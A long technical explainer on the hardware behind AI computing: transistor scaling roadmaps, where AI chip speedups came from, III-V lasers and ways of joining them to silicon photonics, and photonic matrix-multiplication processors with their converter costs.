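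Chipmakers also changed the shape of the transistor. The gate covers one side of the channel in a flat transistor and three sides in a fin transistor. In a nanosheet transistor, it surrounds each of several thin sheets of silicon. Putting more gate around less silicon makes the transistor switch more sharply, so the supply voltage could fall without a large increase in leakage. These changes took silicon from about 1 volt to about 0.7, which was a large part of the benefit expected from InGaAs.

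TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is now producing its first nanosheet generation, N2. Process names such as N2 no longer correspond to any length on the chip. TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* gives the targets for A14, and TSMC (2026) gives those for the other two processes.

| Process | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density | Production |
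| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A14 | N2 | up to 15% higher | up to 30% lower | over 20% more logic | 2028 |
| N2U | N2P, an improved N2 | 3 to 4% higher | 8 to 10% lower | 2 to 3% more logic | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | no figure | no figure | 6% less area | 2029 |

These are useful gains, but A14 is the only full generation among them. TSMC is also moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reported that A16, TSMC's first process with this feature, had slipped to 2027.

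Imec expects the slow pace to continue. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes plans in which the distance between neighbouring gates falls from 48 nm today to 42 nm around 2030, then stays there until after 2035. Most of the later gain in density comes from shorter rows of transistors and, from about 2033, from stacking the electron-carrying transistor of each pair on top of the hole-carrying one. Multiplying gate spacing by row height gives an area of 6,336 square nanometres now and 1,950 in 2038, a 3.2-fold gain in density in about 12 years. Density would therefore double about every seven years, compared with about every two historically.

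On-chip memory has shrunk even more slowly. It consists of six-transistor cells that designers had already packed tightly. TSMC's smallest cell measured 0.021 square micrometres in its 5 nm process of 2020 and was no smaller in N3E, a 3 nm process of 2023. This is a problem for AI chips, which keep as much data as they can near the circuits that do the arithmetic.

### Where the speed of AI chips came from

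AI chips have nonetheless become much faster, mostly for reasons other than the manufacturing process. Nvidia's K20X of 2012 did about 4 trillion operations a second and its B200 of 2024 did 20,000 trillion, a factor of about 5,000. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a 2024 talk to the US National Academies, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally attributed a factor of 32 to smaller number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 3 to the manufacturing process, and 2 each to skipping multiplications by zero and using more silicon. These factors multiply to 4,800.

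Number formats matter because a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The K20X worked on 32-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit ones. Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for each instruction the chip has to fetch and decode. In Dally's figures, from an older 45 nm process, fetching and decoding an instruction and loading its data takes about 30 picojoules, while one simple multiply-and-add takes 1.5. An instruction that multiplies small matrices does over 100 picojoules of arithmetic for the same overhead.

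A factor of 3 probably understates the contribution of the manufacturing process. The B200 has about 208 billion transistors and the K20X had 7.1 billion, and at least two-thirds of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from denser silicon. The matrix units needed those transistors. The total gain is also inflated because it compares 4-bit operations with 32-bit ones, which do more work each. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which holds the number format fixed, found that performance doubled every 2.3 years, or about 37-fold over 12 years. Even so, Dally's breakdown shows roughly how little a better transistor channel could have added. Halving the switching energy, the best case for InGaAs, would have contributed a factor of 2, compared with the breakdown's factors of 32 and 12.5.

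Packages are growing faster than transistors are shrinking. A lithography machine can print about 858 square millimetres at once, an area called a reticle. TSMC now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 for 2028, with about 10 large processor dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. In 2029 it plans to stack one A14 die on another. Dies in the same package can exchange data much faster than separate GPUs can. The two dies of a B200 exchange 10 terabytes a second across their shared edge, while the chip's NVLink connection to other GPUs carries 1.8.

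### III-V transistors in 2025 and 2026

Research on III-V logic continues, but the industry no longer plans to use it. In *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*, imec turns after silicon to sheets of material less than a nanometre thick, such as tungsten disulphide. Tom's Hardware reported that Intel and imec have worked together on making such transistors in a 300 mm factory. SemiAnalysis's coverage of IEDM 2025 highlighted these two-dimensional materials, along with stacked transistor pairs and new metals for wiring.

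Balestra and colleagues described InGaAs transistors with 150 nm gates, which they made large so that they could study the defects separately. The fitted electron mobility was only 400 cm²/Vs, about a quarter of the textbook value for plain silicon. They attribute this to immature fabrication and still see promise in the transistors, but they mostly discuss radio applications. Indium arsenide has found a niche at very low temperatures, and *Cryogenic performance of field-effect transistors and amplifiers* (2025) examines indium arsenide nanowires for amplifiers.

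III-V transistors do suit some electronic jobs better than silicon ones. InP transistors amplify the electrical signals that drive some of the fastest optical modulators. imec's researchers also prefer InP and GaN to silicon for high-frequency radio amplifiers, as *Beyond 5G chip technology* explains. GaN transistors waste little energy when they switch high voltages, so they suit the converters that lower a rack's supply voltage towards the roughly 0.8 volts a processor needs.

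### Cheaper arithmetic, costly distance

Better silicon makes arithmetic use less energy but does little to reduce the energy needed to send a bit one metre. A copper cable's metal and insulation weaken the signal, and this loss rises with the data rate regardless of the transistors at either end. A new silicon process can improve the circuits that send and recover the signal, but they must still overcome the same loss.

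Nvidia's small 5 nm test chip performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second for each watt, according to Dally's slides, or about 0.01 picojoules per operation. Kohli and Teissier estimate that a short copper cable uses 5 picojoules per bit, so sending one 4-bit number to the next processor takes 20 picojoules, as much as about 1,900 operations. A complete GPU uses several times more energy per operation than the test chip, so its ratio is lower, though still in the hundreds. The ratio gets worse as silicon improves. If A14 cuts the energy of arithmetic by 30% and the cable stays the same, 1,900 becomes about 2,700.

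## III-V lasers for data links, and the work of joining them to silicon, 1962 to 2026

Light loses very little power in a fibre the length of a data-centre hall, so nearly all the energy and cost of an optical link are in the devices at its two ends, which generate the light, put data on it and turn it back into current. GaAs has the longest history as the light source. In September 1962 Robert Hall's team at General Electric got laser light out of a GaAs diode, and three other American groups had working diode lasers within weeks. Hall's diode ran only in short pulses at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Diode lasers first ran continuously at room temperature in 1970.

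### Gain, cavity and threshold

An LED and a laser both emit light when electrons drop into holes, but in a laser the light triggers the drop. A photon that passes an excited electron can make it emit a second photon with the same wavelength and direction, a process called stimulated emission. The crystal can also absorb the photon, which lifts an electron back into the conduction band. In GaAs, stimulated emission exceeds absorption above roughly 10¹⁸ conduction electrons per cubic centimetre, and the light then grows stronger as it travels. The gain, g, is this growth per centimetre.

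A laser also needs a cavity, which sends the light back through the crystal many times. In the simplest design this is a strip about 0.3 mm long with cleaved ends, and about 30% of the light bounces off each end because GaAs slows light so much more than air does. The laser turns on when the gain makes up for the losses:

Γ × g = α_i + α_m

Here Γ is the share of the light that overlaps the amplifying layer, α_i is the loss per centimetre inside the crystal, and α_m is the loss through the mirrors, averaged over the length L. If both mirrors reflect a fraction R of the light, then α_m = ln(1/R) / L, or about 40 per centimetre for the strip described above. If 3% of the light overlaps the amplifying layer, the layer needs a gain of more than 1,300 per centimetre.

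The current that provides this gain is the threshold current. Below it the device glows like an LED, and above it most of the added electrons produce laser light. The recombination rate R = B × n × p gives a rough threshold per unit of area:

J ≈ q × d × B × N²

where q is the charge of an electron, N the density of electrons needed, and d the thickness of the layer they occupy. In the diodes of 1962 the electrons spread a micrometre or more from the junction. With d at 2 µm and N at 2 × 10¹⁸, J comes to about 13,000 amperes per square centimetre, and real diodes needed several times that at room temperature.

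In 1963, Herbert Kroemer in the United States and Zhores Alferov and Rudolf Kazarinov in the Soviet Union independently proposed the remedy, a thin layer of GaAs between two layers of a material with a wider band gap, called a double heterostructure. The wider gap on both sides traps electrons and holes in the middle layer. Aluminium gallium arsenide does this well, and because light travels faster in it than in GaAs, it also keeps the light in the middle layer. Reducing the middle layer's thickness d to 0.1 µm cuts the estimated current density to about 640 amperes per square centimetre. Alferov's group ran such a laser continuously at room temperature in 1970, and Izuo Hayashi and Morton Panish did the same at Bell Labs a few weeks later.

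### The lasers that data centres use

The vertical-cavity surface-emitting laser, or VCSEL, emits light from the face of the chip instead of its edge. Kenichi Iga proposed it in 1977 at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, and Honeywell began selling 850 nm versions on GaAs in 1996. The light crosses the amplifying layers vertically, so each pass goes through only about 25 nm of quantum wells. At a gain of 2,000 per centimetre, a pass strengthens the light by only half a percent, so the mirrors have to reflect well over 99% of it.

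Manufacturers grow these mirrors as part of the crystal, from 20 or more pairs of alternating GaAs and aluminium-rich alloy layers. Each layer is a quarter of a wavelength thick. Replacing gallium with aluminium in GaAs barely changes the atomic spacing but greatly changes the refractive index (how much the material slows light), so a few dozen pairs are enough. The alloys that fit on InP differ much less in refractive index, and InP VCSELs have remained a niche product.

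A VCSEL can start lasing at less than 1 mA, its round beam enters a wide-cored fibre easily, and the factory can test every laser before cutting up the wafer. But it emits only a few milliwatts, and its 850 nm wavelength limits it to short links. Companies have recently proposed large VCSEL arrays for use inside AI racks.

Longer links mostly use edge-emitting InP lasers at 1310 or 1550 nm. A plain strip laser emits several wavelengths because many wavelengths, less than a nanometre apart, fit its length. A distributed-feedback (DFB) laser has a fine grating etched along the strip. The grating reflects only light whose half-wavelength inside the crystal matches its period, about 200 nm for 1310 nm light, so the laser emits a single wavelength.

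Data centres use DFB lasers in two main ways. A continuous-wave (CW) laser shines steadily while a separate device puts data on the light, and one laser often supplies two or four lanes. The electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) combines a DFB laser and a modulator on one InP chip. The modulator is a short section whose band gap is slightly too wide to absorb the laser's light. A voltage across the section narrows the gap, so it absorbs the light.

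### Switching the laser, or using a modulator

The simplest way to send data is to vary the laser's current, as most VCSEL links do. The brightness can't follow the current arbitrarily fast, because the number of electrons has to change first. The electron number and the brightness oscillate at a natural frequency that rises with the square root of the current above threshold, and the laser's response falls off soon above that frequency.

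Small lasers therefore have an advantage, but damping limits their speed. Yang, Luong and colleagues (2026, *Experimental Design Space Exploration*) measured ring lasers 50 µm across that reached a bandwidth of 5 GHz. At any current, they would reach no more than about 6 GHz. A 200-gigabit lane with four brightness levels sends over 100 billion symbols a second and needs at least 50 GHz. Good VCSELs reach about 30 GHz, which is enough for 100 gigabits per second. Changing the current also shifts the wavelength slightly, which smears the pulses in a long fibre.

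A separate modulator avoids both problems but wastes light, because it writes the data by blocking much of the beam. Zhang and Yao (2026) compare modulator materials in *Integrated Microwave Photonics*.

In silicon, a voltage pushes electrons and holes into or out of the light guide, which changes its refractive index. The same electrons and holes also absorb some of the light. Because the change in index is weak, a modulator that splits the beam in two, delays one half and recombines them can be millimetres long. A microring modulator is a silicon ring about 10 µm across, placed beside the guide. It removes light only at its resonant wavelength, and a small voltage shifts that resonance on or off the laser's wavelength. Heat also shifts the resonance, so each ring needs active tuning.

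Thin-film lithium niobate responds directly to an electric field, without extra electrons, so its modulators are fast and lose little light. In 2018 researchers showed that these modulators could run at the voltages of ordinary CMOS circuits, but their packaging is less mature than silicon's. Barium titanate responds more strongly, but the quality of its films varies. InP can hold a laser, modulator and detector on one chip, and an EML combines the first two. However, InP waveguides lose more light than silicon ones and take up more room, and manufacturers have to interrupt fabrication to regrow crystal.

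Zhang and Yao consider silicon's flaws generally acceptable for digital links, and silicon modulators now run at 200 gigabits per second per lane. But silicon, lithium niobate and barium titanate can't amplify light in their ordinary forms, so a III-V laser has to supply the light whichever of them carries the data.

### Attempts at a silicon or germanium laser

Silicon emits light so weakly across its indirect gap that the electrons and holes in a silicon laser would absorb more light than they emitted. In 2005 Intel avoided this problem with a continuous silicon Raman laser, which amplifies light by scattering it off the crystal's vibrations. But another laser had to power it, so a III-V material was still needed.

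Germanium came closer because, although its gap is indirect, a direct valley in its conduction band lies only about 0.14 eV above the lowest point. A group at MIT stretched the crystal slightly and added impurities whose electrons filled the lower valleys, so that extra electrons spilled over into the direct one. In 2012 the group made a germanium laser that ran on electric current. It needed about 280,000 amperes per square centimetre to start lasing, almost 6,000 times as much as the best GaAs-based laser described below.

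Alloying germanium with enough tin makes its bandgap direct. The first electrically powered germanium-tin lasers, from 2020, ran only at very low temperatures and emitted at wavelengths beyond 2 µm, where data-centre fibre and detectors work poorly.

### Getting the light across

Silicon photonics, the building of optical circuits in silicon with chip-factory tools, therefore depends on joining a III-V laser to the silicon. Light can pass between them in two ways. In butt coupling, the end of the laser faces the end of the silicon light guide. In evanescent coupling, the two guides lie one above the other. Some of the light in a guide extends slightly beyond its walls, so the light can gradually move into a second guide that runs close enough.

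| Method | Accuracy needed when joining | Usual path of the light | Who does it | State in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate laser and fibre | about 1 µm, at the fibre ends | fibre into a tapered guide | Nvidia, Broadcom | in products |
| Flip-chip attachment | well under 1 µm | butt coupling | GlobalFoundries and others | in products |
| Wafer bonding | loose, since lithography aligns the laser later | evanescent | Intel, Tower Semiconductor | in products |
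| Micro-transfer printing | about 1 µm | either | imec and Ghent University | pilot lines |
| Direct growth | none | butt coupling | imec, University of California, Santa Barbara | laboratories and pilot lines |

The accuracy figures follow from the sizes of the spots of light. Two round spots with diameters a and b can exchange at most a share (2ab / (a² + b²))² of their power. A standard fibre for 1310 nm carries a spot about 10 µm wide and a silicon guide one of about 0.5 µm, so placing one directly against the other would pass only 1% of the light. Engineers therefore taper the silicon to a fine tip, which makes the light spread out. For two equal spots of radius w, a sideways error x reduces the power further, to a fraction

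exp(−x² / w²)

An alignment error of 1 µm reduces the coupled light by 4% with a 10 µm spot, but by 47% with the 2.5 µm spot typical of a laser.

### Separate lasers and flip-chip attachment

The easiest arrangement is a separate laser joined by fibre, which Nvidia and Broadcom chose for their switches with co-packaged optics. The laser stays away from the hot processor, and a technician can replace it. Hou, Yao and colleagues (2026) list the drawbacks in *2.5D co-packaged optical I/O chipsets on a SiON/Si interposer*. The extra fibres or lenses lose light, take up space and cost money. A laser that feeds many lanes must also be powerful, and its concentrated light sometimes damages the end of the silicon waveguide. At high intensity, silicon can also absorb two photons at once, even though neither has enough energy to be absorbed alone.

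In flip-chip attachment, a machine turns a finished laser upside down and solders it to the silicon chip. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) notes that electronics makers have used the method for more than sixty years, but a light guide must be aligned more precisely than an electrical contact. An imec team reported in 2022 that it could place InP DFB lasers to within 300 nm. By the formula above, a 300 nm error loses about 6% of the light. The manufacturer can test the lasers and discard bad ones before attaching them, but the machine has to align them one at a time.

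Hou and colleagues at Zhejiang University and a laser company made the alignment easier by adding silicon oxynitride guides, in which the light spot is micrometres wide. Each joint with a fibre lost about 0.5 decibels, or 11% of the light. They soldered on four InP EMLs of different wavelengths and sent 400 gigabits per second through one fibre, with the lasers at 50 °C. Their chip has no silicon modulators, so it needs more InP than ordinary silicon photonics does.

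Another option is to leave the chips slightly misaligned and use a laser to print a tiny polymer light guide between them. This method, called photonic wire bonding, requires less precise alignment but still makes connections one at a time.

### Wafer bonding

In 2006 Intel and the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) announced the hybrid silicon laser. They bonded a piece of InP-based crystal, with no laser in it yet, onto silicon that already had light guides. Then they etched the lasers out of the bonded crystal with the usual patterning tools, which can align to marks on the silicon, so the crystal did not have to be placed precisely. The first device had a threshold current of 65 mA and emitted up to 1.8 mW.

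Yang, Luong and colleagues describe a recent version with GaAs in place of InP. They coat both surfaces with thin oxides, press them together at 300 °C for 15 hours, grind the GaAs wafer down to 100 µm and dissolve the remaining substrate in acid, leaving a III-V film a little over 2 µm thick. The process destroys an expensive wafer, and the team measured an extra 1.7 decibels of loss at each fibre coupler after bonding.

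The light moves between the materials as the width of the silicon guide changes. Where the guide is narrow, most of the light stays in the III-V layers, which amplify it. Where the guide widens, the light moves into the silicon. This transfer is harder with GaAs than with InP, because the high refractive index of GaAs tends to keep the light in the III-V layers. In *Optical Waveguide-Pair Design*, Smith, Papatryfonos and Selviah (2025) simulated a GaAs-based laser on the 220 nm silicon layer that most factories use, and found that nearly all the light stayed in the III-V layers even above a wide guide. They solved this by adding aluminium to lower the index, but a 1% error in the index of one layer could change the share of light in that layer by up to 30%.

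Intel has sold transceivers with bonded InP lasers since 2016, and by mid-2024 it had shipped more than eight million photonic chips with over 32 million of these lasers. In 2023 Tower Semiconductor, a contract manufacturer, announced bonded GaAs-based lasers on its silicon photonics process.

### Micro-transfer printing

Micro-transfer printing resembles flip-chip attachment but handles many small pieces at once. *Micro-Transfer Printed Continuous-Wave and Mode-Locked Laser Integration at 800 nm* (2025) describes making small laser pieces, called coupons, on their own wafer, covering them in a protective resist, and etching away the layer underneath so that the coupons hang free. A soft rubber stamp then lifts them and presses them into recesses in the target chip. The factory can test the coupons beforehand and never has to run III-V crystal through its main process.

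*A Heterogeneous 200 mm Silicon Nitride Photonics Platform for Visible-to-Near-Infrared Applications* (Akritidis, Jeevanandam and colleagues, 2026) describes lasers made by printing pieces of GaAs onto wafers from imec's 200 mm pilot line. The lasers worked at 970 nm and put about 1 mW into the chip. Unlike silicon, silicon nitride is transparent at that wavelength, but its refractive index is too low for light to pass into it directly from GaAs. The team therefore added a layer of amorphous silicon (silicon without a regular crystal structure) between the two. Light passing from the nitride to this layer lost only 0.35 decibels.

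### Growing GaAs on silicon

Growing III-V material directly on silicon would remove the need for both a III-V wafer and alignment, but the two crystals have different atomic spacings. The atoms in GaAs are about 4% further apart than those in silicon, so about one row of atoms in every 25 has no matching row across the boundary. This creates a line defect along the boundary, called a misfit dislocation. Its ends often turn upwards and pass through all the layers above as threading dislocations.

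GaAs has two kinds of atom and silicon has one, so neighbouring regions of GaAs grown on silicon can start with gallium and arsenic in swapped positions, which leaves faults where the regions meet. GaAs also shrinks more than twice as much as silicon when it cools from the growth temperature, so thick films crack.

Dislocations quickly ruin a conventional laser. Electrons and holes recombine at a dislocation and release their energy as heat instead of light, which helps the dislocation grow. *Gradual degradation in InAs quantum dot lasers on Si and GaAs* (Hughes, Shang and colleagues, 2024) gives typical lifetimes of 1 to 100 hours for quantum-well lasers that fail this way.

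Quantum dots made it plausible to grow lasers directly on silicon. Indium arsenide and GaAs differ in atomic spacing by 7%, so indium arsenide deposited on GaAs gathers into islands after less than two layers of atoms. These islands are the dots. *Low-Defect Quantum Dot Lasers Directly Grown on Silicon Exhibiting Low Threshold Current* (Papatryfonos, Girard and colleagues, 2025) reports dots 6 to 7 nm high and 17 to 22 nm wide.

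The dots also let a GaAs-based laser emit at 1310 nm. Bulk indium arsenide has a band gap of 0.35 eV, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 3.5 µm. Confinement in the dot and compression by the surrounding GaAs raise the energy so much that the wavelength falls below 1310 nm. Covering the dots with indium gallium arsenide reduces the compression and lengthens the wavelength again. Limame, Ludewig and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Epitaxial Growth and Deterministic Device Integration*, used such a layer to reach the 1310 nm band on silicon, though for quantum communication.

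Quantum-dot lasers tolerate dislocations because the dots trap electrons before they can reach a defect. A layer holds around 8 × 10¹⁰ dots per square centimetre, while the silicon-based lasers that Hughes and colleagues tested had 7 × 10⁶ threading dislocations per square centimetre, or one for every 11,000 dots. The dots' strain also makes it harder for dislocations to move, as Compound Semiconductor's *Practical silicon light at last* explains.

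The dots help with heat as well. The next energy level in a dot lies about 0.07 eV above the lowest one, nearly three times the typical thermal energy at room temperature, so fewer electrons escape upwards as the laser warms. Engineers describe the effect on the threshold with

I_th ∝ exp(T / T₀)

where a larger T₀ means less sensitivity to temperature. Yang, Luong and colleagues measured a T₀ of 171 kelvin between 10 and 60 °C in one bonded ring laser, so its threshold rose by only about a third over that range. Above 60 °C, T₀ fell to 35 kelvin.

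### Quantum-dot lasers grown on silicon

Defects still shorten the lives of quantum dot lasers. *Impact of threading dislocation density on the lifetime of InAs quantum dot lasers* reported that reducing threading dislocations from 2.8 × 10⁸ to 7.3 × 10⁶ per square centimetre lengthened the lasers' lives about 100,000-fold at 35 °C.

Papatryfonos and colleagues, mostly at University College London, reduced the dislocation density to below 10⁵ per square centimetre. Between the silicon and the laser, they grew stacks of alternating indium gallium arsenide and GaAs layers, each 10 nm thick. Strain in these layers bends a rising dislocation sideways, where it may meet another and cancel out. Their best lasers began lasing at 6 mA at room temperature. At 80 °C they began at 12 mA and emitted 35 mW, and they worked up to 165 °C, more than 40 degrees above the previous record for a III-V laser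 on silicon. A wide version needed only 48 amperes per square centimetre to begin lasing. The team also built the same lasers on GaAs wafers, and their average threshold was almost identical to that of the lasers on silicon.

The thick filter layers hold the laser several micrometres above the silicon guides, too far for evanescent coupling. Shang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Electrically pumped quantum-dot lasers grown on 300 mm patterned Si photonic wafers*, grew the laser in a pocket etched into the wafer so that its light would come out level with the guide. Dots form well only within about 2.5 °C of the right temperature, and the oxide around the pockets distorted the temperature readings. The team had to lower the setting by about 30 °C before any dots appeared. The finished lasers emitted up to 127 mW from both ends combined and worked at up to 60 °C.

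That experiment did not connect the laser to a waveguide, but a UCSB team led by Rosalyn Koscica did so in 2025, on chips from the AIM Photonics foundry. According to IEEE Photonics Society's *IEEE Study Achieves Efficient Integration of Quantum Dot Lasers on Silicon Chiplets* (2025), the team filled the gap between the laser and the waveguide with a polymer to stop the beam from spreading. Enough light crossed the gap and returned for silicon rings or silicon nitride gratings on the chip to hold the laser to one wavelength. The laser worked at up to 105 °C.

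### GaAs nano-ridge lasers

imec took a different approach that avoids both dots and thick filters. Its lasers appear in De Koninck, Caer and colleagues (2023), in *GaAs nano-ridge laser diodes fully fabricated in a 300 mm CMOS pilot line*, which Nature published in January 2025. The whole process ran on 300 mm silicon wafers in a CMOS pilot line, with no III-V wafer and no bonding:

1. GaAs grows only in narrow oxide trenches, whose walls stop most dislocations, as in imec's transistors of 2013.
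2. Above the trench, the GaAs widens into a box-shaped ridge less than 1 µm across. It contains three quantum wells with 20% indium and has a coating of indium gallium phosphide, which stops electrons from being lost at the surface.
3. Standard tungsten and copper steps add the contacts.

The team estimates fewer than 6 × 10⁴ dislocations per square centimetre, or one per 4 mm of ridge. If the dislocations are randomly distributed, about 60% of the 2 mm lasers and nearly 80% of the 1 mm lasers contain none. More than 300 lasers worked across one wafer.

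The tungsten contacts cause most of the lasers' problems. They absorb light, so the designers placed them 4.8 µm apart, at spots where two patterns of light in the ridge cancel. Because there are few contacts, the current density in each one exceeds 150,000 amperes per square centimetre. The lasers' wall-plug efficiency, the share of electrical power converted into light, was at most 3.3%. The threshold current of one laser rose from 7.5 mA at 25 °C to 30 mA at 55 °C, the highest temperature at which it worked.

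In a 500-hour test at room temperature, the threshold of one of the best lasers rose by 20%. In a later imec study, *Degradation Mechanisms of Monolithic GaAs-on-Si Nano-Ridge Quantum Well Lasers*, Hsieh, Tsiara and colleagues (2025) examined a laser that had run for 1,000 hours. They found that material had migrated beneath a contact and broken through the quantum wells, but saw no sign that dislocations had grown. This is encouraging because engineers can redesign a contact more easily than they can change the spacing of atoms.

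The lasers emit at about 1020 nm, a wavelength that crystalline silicon absorbs. De Koninck and colleagues did not connect them to light guides. They suggest that using more indium, or quantum dots, could move the wavelength towards 1310 nm.

### Quantum-dot microring lasers

The 2026 quantum-dot ring lasers from North Carolina State University, Hewlett Packard Labs and other institutions have the lowest thresholds in this group. Their makers bonded them to the silicon instead of growing them on it. Light circulates in a ring of III-V crystal, and a silicon waveguide beside the ring draws some of it off.

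The laser's behaviour depends on the share of light drawn off on each trip around the ring. With a designed share of 0.7%, the ring in the experiments of Yang, Luong and colleagues began lasing at 0.8 mA but gave little light. With 6.6%, it began lasing at 1.17 mA and reached a wall-plug efficiency of 9.8%. Most rings with a radius of 10 or 15 µm gave almost no usable output because the light stayed in the III-V layers. The best output exceeded 2 mW before the loss at the coupler to the test fibre, which lets through only about 13% of the light.

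A ring laser can emit clockwise, anticlockwise or both, so light may leave by the wrong end of the waveguide. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration and Design of Uni-Directional ... Micro-Ring Lasers*, put a mirror at one end. Threshold currents stayed between 0.79 and 1.12 mA, and with a grating as the mirror, the output was almost 600 times as strong in the wanted direction as in the other.

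| Laser | Joined by | Wavelength | Lowest threshold | Highest power | Temperature reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| imec nano-ridge | growth | 1020 nm | 4.5 mA | 1.75 mW | 55 °C |
| Papatryfonos and colleagues | growth | 1300 nm | 6 mA | 35 mW at 80 °C | 165 °C |
| Shang and colleagues | growth in pockets | 1300 nm | 47.5 mA | 127 mW | 60 °C |
| Yang, Luong and colleagues | bonding | 1310 nm | 0.77 mA | over 2 mW | 70 °C |

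The highest power and lowest threshold may come from different devices. The rings are far too slow for a 100-gigabit lane, but at 5 GHz each ring could carry about 10 gigabits per second with simple on-off signals. A row of rings at different wavelengths could share one fibre. Yang, Luong and colleagues propose the rings for links of 30 to 50 metres within and between racks.

### How long they last

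Lifetime is the main obstacle for lasers grown on silicon. Hughes and colleagues ran quantum-dot lasers at 80 °C for up to 12,000 hours. An unprotected laser on silicon doubled its threshold after 2,700 hours and failed after 5,700. Adding thin layers above and below the dots to keep misfit dislocations away from them raised the extrapolated life to 75,000 hours. A laser grown on GaAs had an extrapolated life of 45,000 hours, but it ran under different conditions, so this does not show that silicon is better. The team aims for a million hours. Shang and colleagues cite another 80 °C test in which 4,000 hours of running gave an extrapolated life of more than 200,000 hours. Koscica's lasers, which did feed light into waveguides, had an estimated life of 6.2 years at only 35 °C.

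A typical lifetime of a million hours, or 114 years, is far longer than the roughly five years that operators keep the equipment. But a large AI cluster may contain hundreds of thousands of lasers, so how often something breaks depends on the weakest ones. Hughes and colleagues attribute the remaining wear to single-atom defects that multiply while the laser runs, and they found signs of these defects in the lasers on GaAs as well as those on silicon. They recommend shallower etching, which would leave the layer of dots intact, and heat treatment after growth.

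A technician can swap a failed pluggable transceiver in minutes, but can't replace a failed laser grown into a silicon chip beside a processor without replacing the chip. Spare lasers on the same chip would help, and ring lasers are small enough to leave room for them.

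## Computing with light, 2017 to 2026

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is the multiplication of a matrix by a vector. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

y₁ = w₁₁ × x₁ + w₁₂ × x₂ + … 

The x values are the data passing through the network, and the w values are the weights set during training. Computing N outputs from N inputs takes N² multiplications. A photonic processor encodes each input in the strength of a light beam, multiplies it by a weight using a device that passes a chosen fraction of the light, and adds the products by combining beams.

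*Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) attributes the advantage of light guides over wires to their having nothing to charge. A long wire that feeds many circuits slows down because the signal has to charge all of them, even though a signal in a good wire travels at least as fast as light in a silicon guide. Neural networks also tolerate small errors, so an imprecise analogue multiplication may be good enough.

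The modern work began in 2017, when Yichen Shen and colleagues built a silicon chip that recognised spoken vowels. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration. Shen later founded Lightelligence, which makes one of the processors described below.

### An interferometer mesh

Shen's chip used a mesh of interferometers. An interferometer has two light guides that meet at a splitter, separate, and meet again at a second splitter. A heater over one guide delays its light slightly, and the delay determines how much light leaves by each exit. The chip encodes numbers in the amplitude of the light wave. The size of the amplitude is the square root of the light's power, and the amplitude can be negative because a delay of half a wavelength flips its sign.

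An ideal interferometer only redistributes light, so it can't perform a multiplication that changes the total power. Designers get around this by factoring the matrix into three:

W = U × Σ × Vᵀ

U and Vᵀ leave the total power unchanged, so meshes of interferometers can carry them out. Σ scales each beam separately, which takes one attenuator per beam. For example, if W has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) and the inputs are 0.8 and 0.4, the correct outputs are 0.7 and 0.5.

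1. The first interferometer mixes the beams equally. One exit carries their sum divided by √2, or 0.849, and the other carries their difference divided by √2, or 0.283.
2. The attenuators pass the first beam unchanged and halve the second, leaving 0.849 and 0.141.
3. The second interferometer mixes the beams equally again, which gives 0.700 and 0.500.

A photodetector alone would measure the powers, 0.49 and 0.25. The chip can also recover the sign by interfering each output with a reference beam.

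An N×N mesh needs N² devices, or 4,096 for a 64×64 matrix. Changing one weight generally changes U, Σ and V together, so a computer has to recalculate the mesh's settings. Zhu and colleagues put the time for this at about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12×12 matrix, during which a mesh running at 5 GHz could have processed 7.5 million vectors. The delay rules out using a mesh for attention, the step in which a language model compares each token (a word or part of one) with others, because both matrices being multiplied depend on the text and change constantly.

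### Microrings and wavelengths

Another common design gives each input its own wavelength and each output its own row of microrings, with one ring per wavelength. Each ring splits its wavelength's light between two detectors, in proportions that depend on how closely the ring's resonance matches that wavelength. The circuit subtracts one detector's current from the other's, so the weight is the difference between the two shares and can be anywhere from −1 to 1.

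In the same example, a weight of 0.75 means that 87.5% of the light goes to the first detector and 12.5% to the second. For a weight of 0.25 the shares are 62.5% and 37.5%. If beams of 0.8 and 0.4 milliwatts reach the first row, then:

- The first detector receives 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.95 milliwatts.
- The second detector receives 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.25 milliwatts.
- The difference is 0.70, as it should be.

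The detector adds the signals, because its current depends on the total optical power regardless of wavelength. Each of the N rows needs its own copy of the inputs, so the chip has to split the light N ways.

Rings can represent negative weights, but a beam can't have negative power, so negative inputs usually need separate passes. In *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoid these separate passes by driving one branch of an interferometer circuit with a + b and the other with a − b, using modulators that respond to the square of the voltage. Since (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab, subtracting the two detector currents gives the signed product.

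### What the converters cost

The data start and end as digital numbers in electronic memory. A digital-to-analogue converter has to turn each input into a voltage, and an analogue-to-digital converter has to read each output. In the model that Zhu and colleagues use, the energy E of one conversion doubles with every extra bit. An N×N core does N² multiplications for every 2N conversions, so if both kinds of converter use the same energy,

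energy per multiplication ≈ 2N × E / N² = 2E / N

This is the main argument for building large cores. Suppose, for illustration, that a converter uses 20 femtojoules for each level it can distinguish. An 8-bit conversion then takes 5.1 picojoules and a 4-bit one 0.32. Per multiplication, the converters use:

| Core | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 × 8 | 1.28 pJ | 0.08 pJ |
| 64 × 64 | 0.16 pJ | 0.01 pJ |
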